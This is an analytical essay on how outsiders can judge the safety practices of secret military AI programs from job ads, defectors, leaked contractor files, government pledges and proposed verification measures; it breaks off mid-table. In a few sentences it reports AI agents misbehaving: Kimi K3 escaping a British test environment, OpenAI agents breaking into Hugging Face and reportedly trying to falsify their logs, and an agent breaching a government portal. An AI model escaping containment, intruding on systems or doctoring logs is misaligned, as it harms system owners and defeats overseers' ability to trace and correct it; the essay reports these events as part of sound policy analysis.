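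Job advertisements show what work an employer is willing to pay for. The PLA recruits civilian staff through public notices that list posts by unit, usually with the degree required, and arms companies advertise much as other firms do. Because anquan can mean either safety or security, "test engineer" (测试工程师) is a more reliable search term than "safety assessor". The description of duties is the most useful part of an advertisement. An engineer who supports the development team probably tests what the developers ask for, while one who reports to a separate quality office may be able to hold back a release. If the same advertisement reappears every few months, the employer may be expanding its testing, or its testers may keep leaving.

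An advertisement doesn't show that anybody took the job, and many institutes fill specialist posts internally. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search would find a suitable advertisement for 30% of programs that employ dedicated testers, and a misleading one for 10% of those that don't. If the initial estimate that a program has testers is 50%, finding an advertisement would raise it to 75%, while finding none would lower it only to 44%.

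Leaked personnel records can show unadvertised postings. In 2026 an international group of news organizations, including Le Monde and Der Spiegel, published findings from more than 2,000 internal documents of Bauman Moscow State Technical University, according to Militarnyi's *Leaked Documents Expose Secret Intelligence Faculty at the General Staff Directorate*. The university's secret "Department No. 4" trains people for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. VSquare reports that one file lists dozens of students with their future assignments, including little-known GRU units. DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia's Military Cyber Training Pipeline* (2026) counts about 250 students in three specialties: special intelligence, attacks on information systems, and protecting information technology. None of the three is AI testing, but a department that trains intelligence officers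 and hackers is an unlikely place to train test engineers.

### Travel limits and vanished authors

Chinese AI researchers have become harder to meet since 2025. That March, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* relayed insiders' claims that DeepSeek staff who worked on models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many of the roughly 130 employees it affected.

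In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some senior people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country rather than by seniority or employer alone, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state executives, but Fortune (2026) described the extension to private companies as new. In September the approval rule was extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to another Bloomberg report, carried in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according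 to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Travel limits on researchers are not evidence about safety practice, because officials would want to stop technology from leaking whether or not the laboratories were careful. But the limits change how an analyst should read other evidence, because a researcher who no longer speaks at foreign conferences may simply lack permission to travel.

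A researcher who stops publishing altogether may have joined a secret project, or a company that doesn't publish, but there are many duller reasons:

- The author was a student who needed one paper to graduate.
- The author retired, fell ill, died or moved into management.
- The author now spells the name differently in English, or the database dropped the journal.
- The author lost a post in a purge.

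Researchers probably stop publishing for other reasons very often, so a single disappearance is weak evidence that someone has joined a secret project. If 200 of an institute's 1,000 authors stop publishing within two years, and ten of them joined a secret project (these figures are invented), the chance that any one of the 200 joined it is 5%. The missing authors' past research may give a little evidence of what the project is doing. A project that hires several specialists in software verification probably wants something verified, though it could also have hired them because they are good programmers.

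### Three defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik ran an institute in Leningrad for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organization that did much of the Soviet Union's research on biological weapons. In October 1989 he defected to Britain during a business trip to France, saying that the work had come to appal him. He told his debriefers that Biopreparat was far larger than Western agencies thought and was developing plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, including his old institute. Their hosts evaded questions, but the visitors saw aerosol test equipment that was hard to explain as civilian research. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons program in 1992.

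Ken Alibek had been Biopreparat's second-in-command and had earlier run an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. He moved to the United States in 1992 and largely confirmed Pasechnik's account, although his debriefers already knew it. American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 found a plant built for production on the scale he described. He was less reliable about things he had not seen, such as the missing filter at Sverdlovsk. Scientists also questioned his claims about viruses that combined smallpox with other diseases. He later ran biodefence businesses, so he profited when people feared biological weapons.

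Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons. The Germans passed the Americans almost 100 reports but did not let American intelligence officers interrogate him before the Iraq war. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that this eyewitness had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 technicians. Al-Janabi had made the story up. Analysts studying a secret program's safety hope to find reports of fatal accidents, so they should be especially wary of such stories.

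American officials believed other sources supported Curveball, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator. Its warning did not reach the people preparing Powell's speech. Satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball said trucks drove into a building, and analysts explained it away as a possible Iraqi deception. UN inspectors visited the site days after the speech and found no sign of weapons work. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, at about the time he claimed to have started working on the trucks. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

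| | Pasechnik | Alibek | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Directed an institute | Second-in-command of the organization | Dismissed before most of the events he described |
| Motive | Alarm at the work | Disillusionment, and later a biodefence career | Asylum, and a wish to see Saddam fall |
| Corroboration | Visits in 1991, Russian admission in 1992 | The same, plus the plant at Stepnogorsk | Weak or false sources; the wall counted against him |
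| Proved right | Size and purpose of Biopreparat | How the organization and its plants worked | The site was real |
| Wrong or doubtful | Little in the public record | Several events he knew second-hand | The trucks and the accident |

Most of what Pasechnik told the British remains unpublished, so his record is clean partly because outsiders can check so little of what he said. In his one correct answer, Curveball described a real building and people he knew there, and those details made the invented part easier to believe.

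If an engineer left a military AI program tomorrow and said that nobody tested its systems, the three cases suggest what to ask:

- What was the engineer's job, when did it end, and do records from someone else confirm this?
- Did the engineer see the missing tests, or hear about them from a colleague in another department?
- Would the story help the engineer to get asylum, money or revenge?
- Can people outside the agency that is hosting the engineer ask questions directly?
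- What trace should exist if the story is true, and has anyone looked for it?
- Do the supporting witnesses have their own knowledge?
- What happened on an ordinary working day? Who approved a test, and who could refuse?

Debriefers mostly asked Soviet defectors about weapons and wartime capabilities, so safety came up only incidentally. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, describes a researcher who died in 1988 after accidentally injecting himself with Marburg virus. This account is more believable than his stories about other branches because someone in his post would have received reports of such an accident. But one death doesn't show how often the laboratory's staff skipped its procedures.

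### Leaks from contractors

Leaked files have described far more people than defectors have, and most of those people work for companies. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking firm, on the code-sharing site GitHub, including chat logs in which staff complain about low pay. The firm had claimed ties to China's police, its Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and Michigan Public (2024) describes it as one of many contractors and subcontractors competing for such work. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, and researchers matched internet addresses in the files to earlier hacking campaigns.

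The Vulkan files came from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company whose engineers worked for Russian military intelligence and for a research facility of the FSB, the domestic security service. An anonymous source, angry about the invasion of Ukraine, gave the files to a German journalist in 2022, and a group of newspapers including The Guardian published them in March 2023. Several Western intelligence services told the reporters that the documents appeared genuine. They are mostly plans, specifications and internal correspondence, so they are better evidence of what the customers ordered than of whether the products worked.

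GoLaxy is a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described about 400 pages of its internal documents, which a disgruntled employee had reportedly leaked. The documents describe a system that uses AI to write propaganda tailored to individual readers. GoLaxy denied running such operations, but the New York Times reported that GoLaxy began removing references to government work from its website after reporters contacted the company. This is only modest evidence that the documents are authentic, since a firm embarrassed by a forgery might do the same. The documents concern propaganda, and they may overstate what the product can do because GoLaxy had reason to impress buyers.

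Files from CyberPeace, a Chinese company with government and military customers, leaked by accident and became public in 2026. Malware had infected a developer's home computer, and the stolen files ended up on an unprotected server. According to The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure*, they describe "Expedition Cloud", a closed network where teams practise attacks on copies of foreign power and transport systems. Experts judged the files authentic because of their volume and variety, including patches, debugging notes and work reports. A forger would have little reason to write hundreds of routine bug fixes. Outsiders do not know which Chinese agency ordered the system.

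Expedition Cloud had a strict design. Its developers separated the control systems from the simulated outside world and recorded every action so that analysts could replay an exercise. These features were meant for secrecy and training, but they would also help contain and study a misbehaving AI agent. Yet the plans for this isolated network were stored on a computer that one developer shared with his wife. An analyst who had seen only the design would have overestimated the project's security.

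Other leaks might hold similar evidence. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* lists project sheets and staff directories among the files leaked from another Chinese security contractor. Project sheets divide a job into tasks, so they would show whether anyone had scheduled time for testing.

### The FSB's unfinished assistant

The fullest leaked account of a security service's AI project comes from Mikord, a software company in Kazan. Hackers broke into its network in December 2025 and passed more than 100 gigabytes of data to a group that helps Russians avoid conscription, and the group gave the data to the news outlet IStories. *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (IStories, 2025) draws on interviews with employees and officials and on two independent experts' examination of the data. Mikord's director admitted the hack. According to The Record, the Defence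 Ministry called reports of a breach of its conscription registry "untrue" and said the registry was working normally. Both statements could be true, because Mikord helped to build the registry but the registry's data sits on a separate closed network.

Confirming the theft does not prove that every page is genuine, since a hacker could add a forged message to a real archive. The AI project has some separate corroboration, because its screen designs were still public on the design website Figma when IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) was published.

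The project, called Pauk ("spider"), was to collect news for the FSB's Second Service, which suppresses political opposition, and let officers question a chatbot about the news and about secret files. The chatbot's answers about a person could include a date of birth, telephone number and licence plate, so a mistake could send officers after the wrong person. The chatbot was to use Meta's Llama 2 model on a network without internet access. The FSB expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

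Mikord, the developer, tried a language model on a month of the FSB's real news summaries to see how it would answer an officer's likely questions. This tested whether the product was useful. IStories gives no error rate and describes no independent trial. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports more broadly that the summaries were used to "train and test" the system, but it relies on the same leak.

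The contract set out more precautions than were taken in the trial. It called for tests at the Second Service's building and required the developers to agree on the list of logged actions with two FSB units. Such a log could help staff reconstruct a failure, or help the FSB watch its own officers. However, Mikord had started work in spring 2024. The FSB unit that formally ordered the system signed its contract with Mikord's client, a research institute that the FSB controls, about a year later.

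Mikord suspended the Pauk project in autumn 2025. A person familiar with the work told IStories that the company could not deliver on time, and a specialist who read the leaked files thought the team lacked experience with language models. Without the leak, an outsider who had heard of Pauk might have wondered whether someone had judged it unsafe.

The messages about the conscription registry, which is a database and not an AI system, show more of the company's daily habits. In July 2024 managers told staff not to send documents or passwords through messaging apps, but both staff and managers ignored this. Employees logged in to each other's computers to record attendance at the office. Testers kept using unprotected laptops after the military's security directorate banned work on them. An expert who read the code found it "poorly covered by tests". One tester complained that he was sent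 to the ministry to write queries but could not check the results against the system's data.

In spring 2024 reviewers at a government centre rated the registry's ease of use as poor and refused to approve it for regular operation. The launch slipped several times, but by autumn 2025 people in more than 60 regions were receiving digital call-up notices. The published material doesn't show whether developers had fixed the faults or officials had overruled the reviewers.

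Security agencies wanted to remove protected people from the registry's records without leaving a trace, so developers designed a module with logging switched off. If it deleted the wrong person's record, nobody could later work out how the mistake had happened.

### Has anyone described how a military tests its AI?

No public defector or leaked file appears to have described how the Chinese or Russian armed forces test an AI system for safety. Pauk belonged to a security service and never entered use, and the conscription registry isn't AI. UNITED24 Media reported that data from an alleged breach of a Chinese supercomputing centre in Tianjin included results of radar tests, but radar tests need not involve AI, and nobody seems to have confirmed the full contents of the data. There is little Western material either. Poulson's *'Your AI is Your Rifle'* uses a leak about the Pentagon's adoption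 of AI mainly to show which companies pitched their products and which tools staff learned to use.

The closest public account comes from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whose interviews +972 Magazine published in April 2024. They described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army approved it for wide use after staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90% correct. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The army denied using AI to identify suspects and called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence. If the officers are right, the army tested the system and accepted an error rate of about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes among the 37,000 people it reportedly marked. An analyst who counted the test as a sign of care, without learning what error rate the army would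 accept, would have misjudged the program.

The lack of Chinese or Russian witnesses is weak evidence about either country's testing. Governments might learn more from insiders if a treaty gave staff a protected way to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that whistleblower programs could start with little preparation, but that their success depends on how many people are hiding a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart are more confident and expect both whistleblowers and staff interviews to work.

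A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year, and they decide independently, a violation known to 200 people has a 63% chance of being reported that year, and one known to ten people has a 5% chance. Training a large language model involves many people, but a decision to skip one test may involve only three or four. In practice, people don't decide independently, because an arrest can frighten everyone at once. China's travel rules could lower the odds further, since a researcher whose spouse also needs permission to leave has fewer chances to defect while abroad, as Pasechnik did in France.

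### Who talks, and what leaks

People who are content with their employer seldom defect or leak its files. The person who leaked GoLaxy's files had a grievance, and the Vulkan leaker objected to a war. A person who worked on the Russian registry told IStories that about 50 members of a team of roughly 100 quit, mostly for moral reasons, when they learned what they were building. Such people may describe a program accurately, but they are more likely to remember what disgusted them than a test that went as planned. Their leaving can also make the program worse, because they may be the ones who would have insisted on testing.

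Leaks from thefts and accidents don't depend on an insider's grievance, but they over-represent organizations with poor security. One of the hackers who broke into the contractor Mikord blamed the low expertise of its developers and managers, and said that an expired firewall licence had helped the hackers get in. If 20% of a state's AI projects were careless and those projects were five times as likely to leak as the others (invented figures), about 56% of the leaked projects would be careless. A reader who took the leaked projects as typical would overestimate the share of careless projects almost threefold.

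Contractors are also a poor sample of secret programs. Mikord worked for the Kvant institute, which worked for the FSB, and according to the attackers Mikord paid some staff the equivalent of $400 to $800 a month. The state's own institutes may employ better engineers but may also face less outside pressure, so it isn't clear whether they are more careful. Hackers once broke into Kvant too and found a 2017 study of using machine learning to detect protest moods online. The study explored what the technology could do, so it reveals little about how Kvant tests a finished product.

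Even within one leak, failures get more attention than routine work, because reporters choose the most striking messages from thousands and pass over bugs that were found and fixed within days. If the whole archive survives, analysts can correct for this by drawing tasks at random from the company's project tracker, counting how many record a test, and noting who ran each test and whether a failed test delayed the release.

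## Judging what governments say about their own AI safety

Defectors and leaks are rare, so most of what outsiders hear about safety in secret AI programs comes from the governments that run them. Leaders promise that people will stay in control, diplomats submit papers to the UN, and spokesmen deny accidents. A government that neglects testing has at least as much reason to do these things as a careful one.

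### When a promise is worth believing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can hold the sender to it. A costly signal is a statement or act that a careless actor would have to give up a lot to imitate. In a hypothetical case where 90% of careful states and 80% of careless ones would announce that humans control their military AI, the announcement raises a 50% estimate that a state is careful to 53% (a likelihood ratio of 1.125). If careless states were just as likely to make the announcement, the estimate would stay at 50%.

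If 30% of careful states and 3% of careless ones would let foreign inspectors watch a weapons trial, an invitation would raise the same estimate to 91%. Without an invitation, the estimate would fall only to 42%, because most careful states would not invite inspectors either.

Spending money on safety doesn't show that a government is careful, because a careless one can fund a safety conference or a new institute just as easily. To be good evidence, a measure has to be harder on a careless government than on a careful one. Inspections meet this test because inspectors are more likely to find something embarrassing in a careless program. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly: incurring a cost up front ("sinking costs") and arranging to incur one later if the promise is broken ("tying hands").

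A law can bind a government more firmly than a speech can. In June 2026, US senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility for military AI, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Congress had passed neither by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing.

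A government can also sign a treaty without intending to comply. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and ran the Biopreparat weapons program anyway. Foreign experts learned more about the program by visiting Biopreparat in 1991 than from sixteen years of Soviet membership in the convention.

### Safety-washing and denial

Safety-washing means appearing more careful about AI safety than one is in practice. Denial means refusing to admit that a failure, a risk or a program exists. The two leave different evidence, so an analyst has to look for them in different places.

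A government that safety-washes publishes principles and pledges, holds conferences, and may set up an institute, but it shows none of the evidence that should follow, such as a named office with power to halt a project, purchases of test equipment, or a system that arrived late because it failed a trial. Secret programs hide many of those traces even when the practice is real, so failing to find them doesn't prove safety-washing. A promise with a date or a number in it is more useful because outsiders can check whether the government kept it, though they should allow time for slow work such as building a test range.

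When a government denies a safety failure, its account has gaps and conflicts with some known facts. The government offers another explanation and withholds the measurements that would test it, as Soviet officials did when they blamed tainted meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

A company that doesn't answer a reporter's question hasn't denied anything, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not immediately answer Reuters' questions for the same article.

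### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The public commitment was new for China, but the United States had made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Britain and France had also made one, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to follow.

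China's promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands is very weak evidence of how careful it is with AI, because almost no leader wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of these weapons, so they would make the same promise whether or not their engineers tested anything. The promise also covers only the final decision. A government could keep it while relying on a poorly tested model to judge whether missiles were on their way, and the leader would then decide on bad information.

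A breach would show up only inside nuclear command systems, where outsiders can't look. But the statement sets a baseline. If China later refused to repeat it, the refusal would be more informative than the original promise, because a government loses some goodwill by withdrawing a statement it could keep without giving anything up.

### The weapons China would ban

In April 2018 China told a UN meeting that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, noticed that China's air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms the same day. The contest was consistent with the proposed ban, which did not restrict research.

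China's definition is narrower still. In papers of 2018 and 2022 it listed five characteristics of the weapons it objects to, which the 2022 paper calls "unacceptable":

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what humans expect.

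Most readers take this to mean that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 would probably be acceptable on that reading. They had no radio link, so nobody could recall them, but as far as anyone knows their software doesn't learn in flight. China has therefore offered to give up a weapon that hardly any commander would want, and a careless state could make that offer as easily as a careful one.

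Another Chinese paper, from December 2021, sets a stricter standard by calling for people to be able to suspend AI weapons at any time. This is only a recommendation, but outsiders could check whether China follows it. A recovered Chinese drone built without a receiver would contradict that advice, as the V2U contradicted Russia's paper.

Chinese diplomats also give general warnings. In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy UN representative, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported. A country that feared falling behind in such a race would have said the same, so his statement is weak evidence of how safely China runs its own programs.

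### Three summits on military AI

Since 2023 the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a short "call to action". In Seoul in 2024 the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. In A Coruña in February 2026 neither signed the joint declaration. Of 85 countries, 35 signed it, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. That report covers the first two summits in a single sentence, which makes it look as if China endorsed neither text.

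China signed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, and America signed the 2024 text but not the 2026 one. A simpler explanation than a loss of care is that the texts became more demanding. The 2026 declaration has 20 principles, including robust testing, clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This roughly fits signalling theory, which holds that states should drop out as a promise becomes harder to keep. But delegates also blamed tension between Washington and its European allies, which is unrelated to testing.

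Signing the text still committed states to little, because it is non-binding and they need to share information about oversight only "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wants restrictions but fears being the only one to accept them. A careful state might stay out for that reason, so a missing signature is weak evidence of carelessness.

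Russia's record at the summits is even less useful, since the Dutch hosts did not invite it in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine. It did take a position at the UN in December 2024, when only Russia and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI. The vote, like Russia's papers on autonomous weapons, is weak evidence of the country's safety practice at home.

### A hotline without a published threshold

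In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) prints both governments' wording. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised it "in November". Otherwise the texts match closely, so together they are better evidence of a real agreement than either would be alone.

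A government's statements about its own AI safety are not much evidence that it is careful. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

A working US-China channel for AI incidents would need domestic systems that a careless state might lack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country.

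A trigger of that kind has the advantage that the victim may discover the intrusion independently. If American defenders traced ten intrusions to runaway Chinese agents in a year and Beijing had warned them about two, they would know that China had either missed or concealed most of them, but they would need more evidence to tell which. A low count would also be hard to interpret if nobody checked it, because a state that monitors its agents well will have more to report than one that monitors them badly.

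A government can still make false claims in an alert as easily as true ones. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents and deliberate attacks. A government would want its rival to believe that an incident was an accident whether its agent had escaped or it had ordered the attack. Logs would help to distinguish the two, but VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly tried to falsify theirs.

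A telephone line between governments does not guarantee that either will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither seems to have reported a separate November exchange, unless the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November counted as one. An outsider can look for evidence that is easier to find, such as a Chinese regulation that requires companies to report AI incidents, or job notices for the people who would receive the reports.

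### One meeting, two accounts

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

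The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. That sentence does not mention military decisions. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) describes a Chinese readout that pledged more cooperation on AI, and says Washington had not yet published its own readout. Xi may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. Until Beijing confirms the military part, an analyst should attribute it to Bessent alone.

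Few known weapons would break the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI, even if Beijing confirmed it. A human is "involved" when a soldier launches a V2U drone, and one drone strike is not a major military action. The United States could also keep the promise while setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for in September. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

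### Motives other than deceit

A government can make a statement that commits it to little without trying to deceive anyone. It may want to reassure a rival that might otherwise strike first, which is a good reason to make the nuclear promise. It may want to shape a future treaty, as China probably does with its list of five characteristics, because whoever supplies the definition decides which weapons are legal. Or it may be addressing its own officials. Xi's July remark about keeping AI under human control, for instance, works as an instruction to Chinese regulators however foreigners interpret it.

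Governments and companies may also want to slow a rival down. Chinese state media accused American AI leaders of this in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for moderating the development of the most advanced AI. According to Channel NewsAsia, China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese government controls both newspapers, so they should be treated as a single source.

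Their suspicion has some basis, because a joint slowdown would keep whoever is ahead in the lead even if the three men were entirely sincere. But executives would ask for a slowdown whether they feared losing control of AI or wanted to protect a lead, so the request doesn't reveal their motive. The editorials don't reveal it either, because Beijing would object to any plan that froze its companies in second place, whatever the motive behind it. If Washington had been behind the campaign, the president would probably have supported it, but Trump wanted AI left alone.

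A more useful test is what the speaker offers to give up. Anthropic has advocated putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Admitting such monitors would be a credible sign that a company is careful, since a careless one would have more to hide from them. China has not proposed such monitors for its own companies. It relies on official standards and outside testing, and lets developers commission assessments from third parties, who may be less independent because the developer pays them.

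American claims about Chinese carelessness deserve the same treatment. Frudd quotes Bessent as saying in the CNBC interview that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An official who wanted to win the race would say this whether or not Chinese developers were careful. His claim about attacks is also false as stated, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Reuters paraphrased him more mildly, as saying that attackers use Chinese models, which is plausible but doesn't show that the developers were careless.

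Two months earlier, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had made almost the reverse claim, writing in a government outlet that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Both officials were describing what the other country's models can do, and neither presented evidence about how their developers test them. Hugging Face said that it had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

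### What a careless state would find expensive

Inspections, protection for whistleblowers, prompt notice of incidents, and joint tests would burden a careless program more than a careful one. Researchers have proposed ways to organize most of these measures, usually to check whether a country is secretly building powerful AI. Each proposal therefore needs to be reassessed as a way to check whether the country is being careful.

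Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat open-source information only as a supplement. Scher and Thiergart set three goals: to locate the chips, to confirm that nobody is using them for a very large training run, and to make sure that model tests are genuine. Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. The table sorts the main ideas by what they would reveal.

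| Measure | Main purpose | What it would show about care |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features, network taps, power sensors | How much large-scale computing a state does, and on which models | Whether a declared model really got its reported test results |
| Counting chips and filming data centres | Where the computing power is | Almost nothing |
| Checking that the tested model is the one in use | Honest scores for capability or danger | Whether the tests covered the real product |
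| Whistleblower rewards and asylum | Hidden projects | Skipped tests and overruled objections, if the rules cover them |
| Staff interviews | Hidden projects | Who may refuse, and what happened after a failure |
| Full-time auditors on site | Banned research | Daily routine, including shortcuts |
| Short-notice inspections | Hidden sites | The equipment and records on one day |
| Incident alerts | Preventing misunderstandings | Whether anyone is monitoring, and how candid they are |

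The technical measures are the most precise for tracking computing, but they help least in judging how careful a program is. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A PLA unit that downloads a DeepSeek model and connects it to a command system trains nothing on that scale, so its work could go unnoticed even under a perfect chip treaty. The technical measures could still help if a treaty required developers to test models for certain dangers before wide release, which is one of the rules Baker and colleagues have in mind. They point out that someone would also have to show that passing the test makes a model safer.

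Inspectors who stay for years would learn much more about ordinary practice. Scher's precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. No army is likely to let foreign inspectors work in its targeting laboratory, but a country might accept auditors at civilian companies that supply the army. Short-notice inspections are easier to promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request one at any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No country has ever used this right, so a careless state might sign a similar clause hoping nobody would invoke it.

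A program with no safety problems to report loses little by protecting whistleblowers. Scher's model is an American scheme that gives informants on financial crime 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter to Chinese researchers whose spouses need permission to travel. More simply, a state could pass a law protecting engineers who report unsafe military AI to its own inspectors. Outsiders could read the law, but they should give it little weight until someone has used it and kept their job.

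Leaders could also limit their own power by issuing an order. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. If Xi ordered PLA officers to refuse any AI system that had not passed its trials, even when a superior told them to use it, each officer would have grounds to object. Giving that order would be much riskier for Xi than making the statement about human control, especially during a purge.

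How much a joint test demands of each government depends on the details. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each side could do that with a set of slides, but letting the other side run agreed tests on a real model would demand much more. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. They warn that today's chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined state.

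Even an act that requires a sacrifice can be evidence of something other than concern for safety. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules. The delay hurt them in a fiercely competitive market, so it is good evidence that Chinese officials can stop a product. But the rules were largely about political content, so the delay is much weaker evidence that officials would stop a military system that malfunctioned.

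If governments adopted any of these measures, they would probably keep the results confidential, and most of the technical proposals are designed to keep them so. People who work from open sources would see only which measures a state accepted, how long it took to admit the first inspectors, and whether it later sent them home.

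## Correcting for mirror-imaging and other analyst errors

Even honest official statements leave out most of a secret program, and analysts tend to fill the gaps with assumptions about the people who run it. Heuer warned against mirror-imaging, assuming that another state will act as one's own would in the same circumstances. In one of his examples, American intelligence agencies had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many officials dismissed it because they couldn't think of an enemy on whom South Africa could usefully drop a bomb. South Africa later admitted that it had built six nuclear weapons.

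The opposite error is to assume that a rival must be reckless because it is a rival. This error has no settled name, but Heuer described a tendency that contributes to it. People tend to explain other people's actions by their character and their own by their circumstances. An American analyst may blame a tight budget when an American drone enters service without proper trials, but blame indifference when a Chinese drone does.

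Each assumption produces its own reading of the same evidence about AI.

| Evidence | Read by someone who assumes similarity | Read by someone who assumes recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations require trials | The trials take place | The rules are for show |
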